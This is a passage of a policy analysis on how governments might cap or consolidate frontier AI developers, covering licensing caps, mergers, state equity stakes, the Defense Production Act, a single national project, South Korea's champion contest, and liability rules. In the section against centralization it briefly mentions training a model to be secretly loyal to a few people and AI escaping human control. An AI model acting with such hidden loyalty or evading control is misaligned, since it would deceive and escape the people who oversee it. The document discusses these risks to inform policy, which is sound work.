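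Other evidence is less conclusive. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office reported that the DEA had missed its own deadlines for setting quotas in every year from 2001 to 2014, but the DEA's data were too unreliable to establish whether the delays had caused shortages. When the attention-deficit drug Adderall ran short in 2022, many patients blamed the quotas. The DEA calculated that manufacturers had sold only about 70 percent of what they were allowed to make, so the national total was not the constraint that year. An individual company might still have reached its own limit while another left part of its quota unused.

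### What this means for a cap on AI developers

The argument from scarcity applies poorly to AI. A government can't create more radio frequencies, but manufacturers make more AI chips every year, so a limited supply of chips would not justify a fixed number of developers for long. The argument from theft applies better. Unlike a stolen drug, a stolen model can be copied without limit, which makes the case for a low number stronger than it is for morphine. It also means that one leak from a permitted developer could undo the benefit of excluding the others.

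An AI cap would need one office with clear authority over the number. The Justice Department was trying to preserve four wireless carriers while the FCC was investigating the fourth, and in the cannabis case the DEA invited growers to apply, but Justice Department lawyers then held them up. In AI, the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency and the Super Intelligence Force already share responsibilities. If Commerce cut off a developer's foreign customers for long enough, the developer could in practice lose its place under the cap, even if the office in charge of the cap wanted to keep that developer.

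Revising the number would also take time. The FCC needed fourteen years to replace the two-carrier rule, in a market that grew faster than it expected. Filling a vacant place would be slow by the standards of AI, too. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run would grow more than 2.5-fold during an auction as quick as the FCC's and about 20-fold during hearings as slow as the FCC's. A legislature could require a yearly review of the number, but the DEA's missed deadlines suggest that it should also specify what happens when the review is late.

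If a permitted developer failed, the quickest remedy would be for the remaining developers to take over its customers and computing contracts, much as painkiller companies that already had factories took over a failing producer's share. That would leave fewer developers than the cap allows. A replacement might struggle even with generous help, since Dish failed despite receiving 9 million customers and seven years' access to a rival's network.

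An AI developer's debts would also be much larger. Three tower companies are claiming more than $7 billion from Dish Wireless, against a $2.4 billion fund that the FCC made EchoStar set up (Neenan 2026, *Dish Wireless Bankruptcy Case on Two-Week Pause for Negotiations*). The non-cancellable part of Anthropic's reported computing commitments is nearly sixty times as much, which would add to the pressure on officials to renew a developer's place.

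Outside pressure ended both limits. The two-carrier cellular market lasted almost twelve years, even though cellular had millions of customers, companies were eager to pay for licenses, and Congress wanted the auction money. Cannabis researchers had no comparable allies and waited more than fifty years for their limit to end. Excluded AI developers would be well funded, so they would probably resemble the cellular applicants more than the cannabis growers, but the permitted developers would have far more money to resist them. An expiry date in the law would help the excluded developers by shifting the burden of persuading Congress to act onto the permitted ones.

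## State-directed mergers and a single national project

Besides controlling who may enter, a government can reduce the number of frontier developers by combining existing ones. It could allow or encourage private mergers, take shares in the companies, direct computing power to a chosen project, or nationalize the field. More coercive measures need clearer authority from Congress.

### Allowing mergers

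The Clayton Act of 1914 bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission review large deals in advance and can ask a court to block them. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies add up the squares of each company's percentage market share and presume a merger illegal if it raises that total by more than 100 points, to above 1,800.

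If OpenAI and Anthropic each had 30 percent of the market, their merger would add 1,800 points (2 × 30 × 30), eighteen times the amount that triggers the presumption. A merger of two developers with 5 percent each would add only 50. Merger law therefore lets small developers combine but obstructs the merger that would do most to end the race among the leading developers.

An administration that favored a merger could decline to sue to block it. But state attorneys general can sue on their own, as several did in 2019 to stop T-Mobile and Sprint from merging, although they lost. Under a recognized defense, courts may also allow the purchase of a developer that is running out of money if no less harmful buyer exists.

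Some deals remove a developer without a formal merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and paid about $650 million, mainly for a license to its models. Inflection is no longer counted among frontier developers. Britain's competition authority decided that hiring a team along with its know-how could count as a merger, then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Germany's regulator also considered the deal a merger but lacked jurisdiction because Inflection did little business in Germany.

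SpaceX's takeover of xAI in February 2026 was a full merger, but it did not reduce the number of frontier developers because SpaceX did not train frontier models.

### Encouraging mergers: the defense industry

In 1993, with military budgets falling after the Cold War, Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the largest weapons companies to dinner at the Pentagon. They told them that the government could no longer support all their companies. One executive later called the dinner the "Last Supper". That year the Pentagon also began to let merged companies bill it for some of the cost of closing plants and moving staff, if the merger saved the government money.

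According to the Pentagon's 2022 report *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base*, the number of prime contractors, which sell major systems directly to the government, fell from 51 in the 1990s to 5 by 2022. Over that period, the number of companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 to 3, and the number making satellites fell from 8 to 4.

Official encouragement to merge did not exempt defense companies from merger law. In 1998 the Justice Department, with the Pentagon's support, sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, and the companies abandoned the deal. By then most of the large defense mergers had happened.

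The 2022 report found that consolidation had reduced competition and increased the risk of shortages, and it called for stricter merger reviews. A 2020 study by the economists Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan found that concentration led the Pentagon to award more money without competition or after only one bid, and to use more contracts that reimburse a company's costs instead of fixing a price. But they found no significant increase in the cost of large weapons systems. They infer that the government's buying power kept prices down, since it is often the only buyer.

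One later merger helped shrink a field further than anyone intended. Northrop bought a leading maker of rocket motors in 2018. The next year Boeing withdrew from the competition to build a new nuclear missile, partly because Northrop now owned a supplier Boeing needed. That left Northrop as the only bidder. By 2024 the program's estimated cost had risen 81 percent, to about $141 billion. Much of the increase came from the launch sites, so a second bidder might not have prevented it.

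The Pentagon would have much less influence over AI developers than it had over weapons companies. In July 2025 it signed contracts with four AI companies worth up to $200 million each (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). $200 million is about 0.3 percent of OpenAI's current yearly revenue. Weapons companies also merged because their market was shrinking, whereas the AI market is growing fast. The finding on prices is also unlikely to apply to AI, because AI developers have millions of customers, none with the Pentagon's bargaining power.

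### Taking shares

The US government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The model for AI is the August 2025 Intel deal, in which the Commerce Department agreed to provide up to $8.9 billion for about 10 percent of the chipmaker. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the deal did not include a board seat. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel, by contrast, lets it veto some corporate decisions. The government's control therefore depends on the terms of the deal as well as the size of the stake.

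On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had proposed a version of this idea, a "Public Wealth Fund", in April, and under the plan discussed in June it would donate the shares. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that Sam Altman wanted leading AI companies to each give the government a 5 percent stake. OpenAI is reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, at which its 5 percent would be worth $70 billion. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic was not in talks about giving up shares.

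Trump then ruled out nationalizing the laboratories in an interview with TIME on 28 September, but when the interviewers asked about shares, he replied "I might". *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion.

The government paid for its Intel stake with subsidies and contracts that Congress had already funded for chipmaking. AI developers have no comparable subsidies to convert into shares, so donated shares appeal to an administration that doesn't want to ask Congress for money. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government had built its portfolio "without legislation", whereas Congress authorized the bank rescues of 2008. He expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate the stakes in 2027.

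A 5 percent stake without a board seat would not remove any developer, but it could discourage newcomers because the government would profit from the companies it regulates. DeHaven compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, an emergency order against OpenAI would reduce the value of shares held for the public, while an order against a start-up would not. Supporters answer that the public deserves a share of the profits from a technology that grew partly out of publicly funded research, and that ownership would give the government influence over how companies use it.

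Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own 50 percent of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If those shares carried votes, the government could appoint directors at three rivals and slow them down together, or merge them. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that antitrust law does not apply to the federal government itself, but the law would still apply to the companies. Sanders's plan would need an act of Congress, and shareholders would probably argue in court that it took their property without payment.

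### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry toward military needs. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the government's power to put its orders ahead of other customers' is well established and routinely used, but the act's other powers are largely untested. These appear to let the president force a company to accept a contract, and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense.

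Allocation could create something close to a national project without changing who owns the developers. The president would tell Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the other cloud companies to assign their best chips to one laboratory or joint venture. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, whichever the president left out could no longer train a competitive model. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* mentions a second theoretical route, ordering developers that fail the government's conditions to give priority to other work. It calls both routes unlikely and says that no one has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Rozenshtein counts the redirection of medical supplies during the pandemic as a use, but he too considers the power largely untested.

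According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. He could probably make that case for advanced chips, but would find it harder to show that national defense requires a single developer, because the government already buys from several.

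The administration came close to testing the act in February 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the act unless the company gave way. Rozenshtein thinks both sides had reasonable arguments if the Pentagon wanted only to drop the contract terms, since the Pentagon could say the model itself would stay the same. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would look much more like demanding a new product, which the act does not clearly allow.

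Lawfare, a legal publication, reported that the administration had apparently abandoned the threat within days. The administration labeled Anthropic a security risk to the military's supply chain and ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. According to Harris and Cho, one court permanently blocked a key designation and an appeals court upheld another. Rozenshtein's point that Hegseth needed only a credible threat, not a victory in court, would apply equally to a president who wanted two developers to merge "voluntarily".

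The act also needs regular renewal. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that a stopgap spending law now funds the government until 11 December, and a draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension of the act, probably to the same date. Trump used the act on 22 October to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would renew the act until 2031 but limit its priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters. Under that bill, a president could no longer use those powers for an AI project merely by calling it necessary for defense,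 but could still declare an emergency.

### Nationalization

The original Defense Production Act let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authorization from Congress. Nationalizing AI developers would therefore almost certainly require a new law.

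The Fifth Amendment would also require fair compensation, which normally means the market price. At $1.4 trillion, OpenAI alone would cost more than 150 times what the government agreed to pay for its Intel stake. A temporary takeover would be cheaper. The government ran the railroads as one system from the end of 1917 until 1920 and paid their owners according to average earnings over three earlier years. Under that formula, the owners of AI companies that have lost money for years would receive little, so they would sue for more.

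The government could buy a developer's servers and models, but it could not force researchers to stay, and some might leave to found rivals. The government would also have to decide whether foreign researchers could work on a secret project. Lutnick's June order, which covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, suggests that excluding them could disrupt a laboratory quickly.

Merging all the American developers would still leave several in the world. On the generous count of seven American and six Chinese developers, the total would fall from thirteen to seven.

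### The case for one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for a single national project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to bring the leading laboratories into one secure effort by 2027 or 2028. He argued that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese intelligence, and that the United States needed a safe lead so it could slow down when the most dangerous work began. He also preferred an elected government's chain of command to decisions by company executives.

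Pooling computing power might increase that lead. On Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading American laboratories used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch's median scenario, a 3.5-fold increase equals about ten months of growth. This is an upper limit, because much of the hardware serves customers, who would lose service if the project used all of it for training.

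Other advocates want several countries to share control. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium in 2023. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.) The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Their paper does not address whether governments would agree.

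Belfield, who proposed the compute permits described earlier, suggests that the United States, its allies and private companies form a partnership to carry out frontier training runs. He expects it to have more legitimacy than a project run by one state or by large technology companies. A later Forethought paper takes as its model Intelsat, a satellite organization that the United States founded with other countries in 1964. The United States at first held a majority of the votes, and membership later grew to more than a hundred countries. This precedent suggests that a leading country can bring others in without giving up control at the start. But Intelsat's members wanted telephone and television links, which are easier to share than a technology that each government may see as a weapon.

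An allied project would exclude China and possibly make it more determined to compete. The consortium avoids that problem only if China joins, and both countries would then have to let inspectors look for secret training runs. Such runs are a bigger problem here than under the permits described earlier, because a government does not need to sell its model.

### The case against it

Forethought accepts that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but doubts the effect would be large. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, because rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

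A merger could speed up American development without widening the lead over China, because Beijing might respond by merging its own laboratories. A large public project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause later, however large the lead.

Forethought thinks a single project would be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to defend and better government protection. It would also be a more tempting target, so a foreign intelligence service would try harder and sooner. A very large project might even have more buildings and employees to target than several small ones. Forethought expects the extra protection to stop weaker thieves more reliably than it stops China, which has the most resources and the strongest motive.

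Forethought tentatively opposes centralizing, mostly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose misconduct, such as training a model to be secretly loyal to a few people. It would have less reason to sell its best models to the public, and the president could supervise it far more closely than he could supervise several companies. Forethought thinks this would make a coup easier. Designers could add checks and balances, but Forethought has not seen a plan that would stop the project from ignoring them once it became powerful enough.

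The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects more broadly that competition reveals which ideas work, whereas officials running AI companies would decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. It recommends broad taxes and general regulations instead. It puts outright ownership and equity stakes in the same category, since both assume that AI is too important to leave to markets. But a minority stake of the Intel type would leave the companies competing, so the argument about lost competition applies much more strongly to a single project.

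Some supporters of centralizing reply that it will happen anyway, so the government should do it early and well. Forethought disagrees, arguing that rising training costs could reduce the number of projects without reducing it to one, because a second project can survive if revenue is more than twice the cost of training. Similarly, in the earlier free-entry model, a second firm can cover its fixed cost once a monopolist would earn 2.25 times that cost. The multiple is above two because competition lowers the price.

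### What the disagreement depends on

If the government can secure several developers' models and stop them from rushing, a merger adds little safety and concentrates a lot of power. Congress has not yet passed any of the bills that would regulate developers this way, which strengthens the case for a single project. But a government that can't write and enforce safety rules for five companies may not run a single laboratory well either. Forethought similarly argues that good versions of both arrangements require a competent government.

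China's response matters as much, and there is little evidence about what it would be. A merger would help most if Chinese developers lacked the chips to respond.

People also disagree about which disaster is more likely. The Forethought paper puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10 percent, lower than many researchers do, and says a higher figure could change its conclusion. Someone who accepted Gan's estimate of 53 percent with two competing laboratories might accept considerable political danger to eliminate the last rival.

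Forethought's analysis, last updated in March 2025, assumes that the alternative to a single project is several fairly independent companies. The 2026 approvals weaken that assumption. Officials have since delayed releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the president has considered owning part of each. If government control over separate companies keeps growing, merging them would concentrate power by less than Forethought feared, because power would already be more concentrated without a merger.

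Forethought also describes arrangements between the two extremes. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then give several companies access to models close to the best to adapt and sell. One organization would then do the most dangerous work, while customers could still choose between sellers. Alternatively, several developers could continue but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This is close to the compute permits described earlier and would require no merger.

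## Subsidies and public contracts for national champions

A government can also favor some developers without merging companies, by giving them money, chips, data or contracts. Most governments that do this want a national champion that can compete internationally. They rarely intend to reduce the number of developers, but their support can still drive other firms out of the market.

### How favor changes the number

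Officials choose a firm and give it subsidies, which lower its costs, or public contracts, which guarantee it sales. The firm can then train larger models and hire better staff. Other firms must raise the same money from investors, who may hesitate to fund competitors of a firm the state supports.

The effect on the number of developers depends on the kind of support. In the earlier example, the market has a size of 100, and four firms each earn 4 before paying a fixed cost of 3.5 (in billions of dollars a year). If a government pays the whole fixed cost of a fifth firm, each firm's earnings drop to 2.8, which is less than the fixed cost, so one of the unsubsidized firms eventually leaves and the total returns to four. If the existing firms have computing bills they can't cancel, all five may continue for years.

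A guaranteed purchase is harsher on rivals. Suppose the government reserves a fifth of the market for one of the four firms. Each firm then earns 3.2 in the open market. Reserved sales keep the favored firm in business, but the other three can't cover their costs, so one leaves and three remain. The number of firms rises only if the champion serves customers that the existing firms would never have had, such as ministries that refuse to use foreign models.

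### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea selects its champions through a public contest that its science ministry launched in June 2025. The original goal was a domestic model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's best (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Five teams started, and the ministry planned to eliminate some in each round and concentrate chips and data on the rest.

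In January 2026 the South Korean government dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud from its sovereign AI project. Naver had been a favorite, but the rules require teams to train their models from scratch, and The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports that the ministry found Naver had fine-tuned overseas models. Officials had meant to keep four teams, so they opened an extra place. Naver, NC AI and Kakao, an internet company that had missed the first shortlist, declined to apply, and the place went to a start-up, Motif Technologies. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026), NC AI says it will focus on AI for particular industries, which suggests that the contest helped turn one firm away from general-purpose models.

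Motif lasted until August. Its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, well ahead of the start-up Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG AI Research (31), according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The ministry itself called it the best model from outside the United States and China, as Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports. It still came last of the four. Seo (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24, gives the breakdown:

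| Part of the evaluation | Maximum points | Best team | Best score | Average of four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | Motif | 11.9 | 9.48 |
| Tests by a state agency | 15 | SK Telecom | 13.4 | 13.05 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | LG | 29.5 | 28.75 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | SK Telecom | 11.6 | 10.53 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | LG | 7.6 | 7.03 |

Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index was worth only about 4 points out of 100. The agency's tests barely separated the teams, so Motif must have lost most of its ground in the expert and user scores. Those scores may have been fair, since a model can do well on tests and be awkward to use, and the experts also scored each team's plans and its likely contribution to the economy. But the published averages imply that Motif finished less than six points behind the winner, so slightly different weights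 could have kept it in the competition. Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores. The other three teams went on to the final round.

### From two finalists to one company

The ministry will choose two finalists in February 2027 and plans to give each 1,000 GPUs (the processors used to train AI) for the year. Officials no longer expect that to be enough, and after Anthropic previewed Mythos, they decided to add a second program. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government would invest 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, in what might be a single company involving the country's leading developers. The money would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips for 3.9 trillion won and training data for 0.8 trillion, and private investors would have to match the government's investment. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the competing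 companies had told the ministry that they would need to pool resources to reach the frontier.

Even if each Vera Rubin chip did the work of ten H100s, the 10,000 chips would provide about a sixth of the computing power SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. Under the assumptions in the earlier permit example, they could complete a training run of about 3.4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, somewhat less than xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. This scale fits the government's stated aim of competing with the leading Chinese open-weight models.

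Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament on 23 October that he had first considered handing the project to the contest's two winners. The Korean news agency Newspim reports that he dropped the idea because support would have jumped from about 1,000 GPUs to more than 10,000, which would have looked like favoritism. He chose an open call for applicants instead. An opposition lawmaker still objected that funding a company with 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion won of private money could amount to a monopoly privilege. The two winners may keep an advantage because the government will invite them first, according to *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다* (Lee, 2026).

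The two programs may not coexist for long. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public agencies to abandon the contest's models once a better one exists (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, with 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and training specialists (Korea Times, 2026, *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year*). That is close to what the ministry had sought, but it is unclear how much will go to the frontier project.

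Korea is also creating customers for domestic models. Teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao will start free public AI services on 15 December, according to *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (The Korea Times, 2026). *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (Seo, 2026) reports that the science ministry proposed 250 billion won for these services in 2027, enough for about 10 million daily users. Kakao therefore gets public money for services even though it lost the contest for model subsidies.

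### American contracts and the exclusion of Anthropic

The US government has held no such contest, but its largest AI contracts have gone to a few companies. The Pentagon's four 2025 contracts went to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. In civilian agencies, low prices kept newcomers out. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models for $1 per federal agency in August 2025, and Google and xAI soon offered theirs for less than 50 cents. A start-up that needs revenue can't match that, and after a year or two of nearly free use, agencies may find it hard to switch.

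A favored supplier can also lose its position, as Anthropic did. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The talks failed in February 2026, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified networks.

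In March the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws (see the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). This designation lets the government bar its contractors and subcontractors from using a company's products. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the courts disagreed.

In August, a federal judge in California found one of the Pentagon's two supply chain risk designations of Anthropic to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority did not dispute the California court's conclusions and accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law depends on what a company does, whatever its motive.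 They reasoned that because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task the Pentagon considered necessary (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

Officials could make a similar case against any frontier developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests and can update them later. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key points, although Congress's words describe a different kind of threat.

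Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request still appeared to be pending in early December.

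The surviving designation covers only Defense Department work, and Anthropic could easily afford to lose its Pentagon contract, which was worth at most $200 million, or about 0.25 percent of its annualized revenue in November. The designation could do more damage if contractors with both military and private clients found it simpler to drop Claude everywhere, but Anthropic's growth does not suggest that many have. The same designation could ruin a start-up that earned half its income from the military. Excluding a company from government contracts is therefore a weak way to remove a leading developer, and it works best against small firms, which a government would have least reason to remove.

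### Europe and China

France's champion is Mistral, which three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in 2023. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, joined its first funding round. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all its services access to Mistral's models. Most of Mistral's funding has been private, however, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML in the €1.7 billion round of September 2025.

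The European Union has spread its support more thinly. Its Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024 chose four start-ups from 94 applicants and gave each €250,000 and 2 million GPU hours on a supercomputer. On the Nvidia A100 chips of Italy's Leonardo supercomputer, that is enough for a training run of about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for models that pose systemic risk. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

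China was the first country to try to choose its AI leaders. In 2017 its science ministry named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek as a national team, each with its own specialty, and by 2019 it had added eleven more. Of the six Chinese developers in the generous count of late 2026, only Alibaba had been on that team. But the ministry was choosing leaders in fields such as self-driving cars and medical imaging, and Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek did not yet exist in 2017.

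More recent Chinese support has come from rival cities. In March 2025, state-backed funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested a total of 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) in Zhipu, now called Z.ai. When local governments each back their own favorite, public money can keep more developers in business than if the national government chose just one.

### Whether state money adds developers worldwide

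Programs like Korea's narrow the field at home but could widen it abroad, if they produce developers that would not otherwise exist. The best-known state-backed laboratories outside the United States allow a rough test:

| Developer | Role of the state | Would probably exist without it? | In the generous count of thirteen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (China) | Investment from city funds | Yes | Yes |
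| Mistral (France) | Investment, military contract | Yes | No |
| LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Motif (South Korea) | Chips and data through the contest | Yes | No |
| Aramco (Saudi Arabia) | Owner | No | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) | Founder and funder | No | No |

Only Z.ai reached the list of thirteen, and it also had large private investors. The two developers that depend entirely on a state have fallen behind. The institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, then among the best open-weight models, in 2023, but neither the institute nor Aramco appears in the 2026 rankings and lists used for the generous count. So far, state money does not seem to have added a frontier developer. Chinese subsidies are hard to trace, though, and could have been decisive for a company that appears to be privately funded.

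State support has strengthened a group of developers just below the frontier. LG says that in its own tests of agent skills, the latest version of its model narrowly beat DeepSeek's lightweight V4.1 Flash on three of four and lost to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on three of four. If the 4.7-trillion-won project brings a Korean developer to the frontier, the number of frontier developers worldwide would rise to fourteen, while Korea's field would shrink from five teams to perhaps one company.

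American restrictions give other governments a reason to keep subsidizing their own developers. Lutnick's order of June 2026 cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models overnight, and governments that saw this may want a developer of their own, even a second-rate one. A tight US cap could therefore increase the number of developers elsewhere.

### Whether chosen firms succeed

The closest historical parallel is France's *Plan Calcul* of 1966. The United States had refused to export a powerful computer that French nuclear researchers wanted, so the French government merged several firms into a national computer maker, CII. CII survived on state orders, never became a serious rival to IBM, and merged with a partly American-owned company about ten years later.

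South Korea has had more success. The economist Nathan Lane found that the industries it targeted in its 1973–1979 drive to build up heavy industry grew faster and kept their advantage after the support ended. But he studied whole industries, so his result doesn't show that officials chose the right firm within each one.

Subsidies seem to work better when the recipients compete. Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied medium and large Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007 and found that subsidies did more for productivity in competitive industries, and when officials spread the money among firms instead of concentrating it. That evidence favors Korea's original contest over backing a single company. But few of those manufacturers faced costs close to those of a frontier training run, which may be too expensive for a mid-sized country to pay for twice.

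### Keeping purchasing open to newcomers

NASA has picked firms to support without committing itself to them. In 2006 it chose two young companies, SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, to develop cargo spacecraft, and paid them only when they reached agreed milestones. When Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise enough private money, NASA ended the agreement and replaced it with Orbital Sciences. By 2013, SpaceX and Orbital Sciences were both delivering cargo to the space station. The Air Force, by contrast, bought its large launches from a single joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and did not certify SpaceX as a competitor until 2015, after SpaceX had sued.

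Agencies could buy AI in the same way, by keeping at least two suppliers, paying for results in stages, and reopening a supplier's place when it falls behind. The White House budget office went partway in April 2025, when it issued guidance telling agencies to avoid depending on one AI vendor and to make sure they can take their data elsewhere. A bill that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Eric Schmitt introduced in December 2024 would have required the Pentagon to award AI and cloud contracts competitively, but it did not pass.

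Neither measure deals with dollar-a-year offers. An agency could refuse prices far below cost, though it would then have to explain to taxpayers why it paid more. Publishing the conditions of use before companies bid would also help, because a developer that objects could stay out without being labeled a security risk. The government would still exclude developers that insist on stricter limits, which may be the more cautious ones.

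## Liability and mandatory insurance

A government can also reduce the number of frontier developers without choosing suppliers, by changing who pays when a model causes harm. A start-up would need no permission to train a frontier model, but investors may not fund a company that one lawsuit could ruin, and customers may not buy from one without insurance. Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that developers can hardly sell to large businesses without general liability and cyber policies. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI companies and could gain if such insurance became compulsory.

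### Negligence and strict liability

In most American injury cases, the victim must prove that the defendant was negligent, meaning it took less care than it reasonably should have. Trout notes that courts tend to compare the defendant's conduct with the best practices of its industry. A developer that does what its rivals do can therefore escape liability even if the whole industry is careless.

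Gabriel Weil, a law professor, is the best-known advocate of using lawsuits to control catastrophic AI risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that American law should apply strict liability to the development of frontier AI, much as it already does to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the defendant's activity caused the harm, not that the defendant was careless.

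Strict liability costs careful developers more than negligence does. A developer that has taken every reasonable precaution might still have a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. It should owe nothing under negligence, but under strict liability it can expect to pay an average of $10 million a year, which might be enough to keep it from entering the business.

### Developers that cannot pay

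Either rule deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses the term "judgment-proof" for parties that can't pay the full amount they owe. Shavell later expressed the problem as a formula in which x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the resulting probability of an accident, h is the harm and y is the party's assets. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h, but the party chooses the level that minimizes x + p(x)·min(y, h).

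A company with $100 billion in assets would expect to pay $10 million a year for the risk just described. A start-up with $100 million would expect to pay only $100,000, because bankruptcy would wipe out the rest of the debt. If a safeguard costs $1 million a year and halves the risk, the large company would buy it to save $5 million in expected liability. The start-up would not, because it would save only $50,000. Liability without compulsory insurance therefore gives small developers a cost advantage, and could keep more of them in business than if they had to pay for all the harm they risk.

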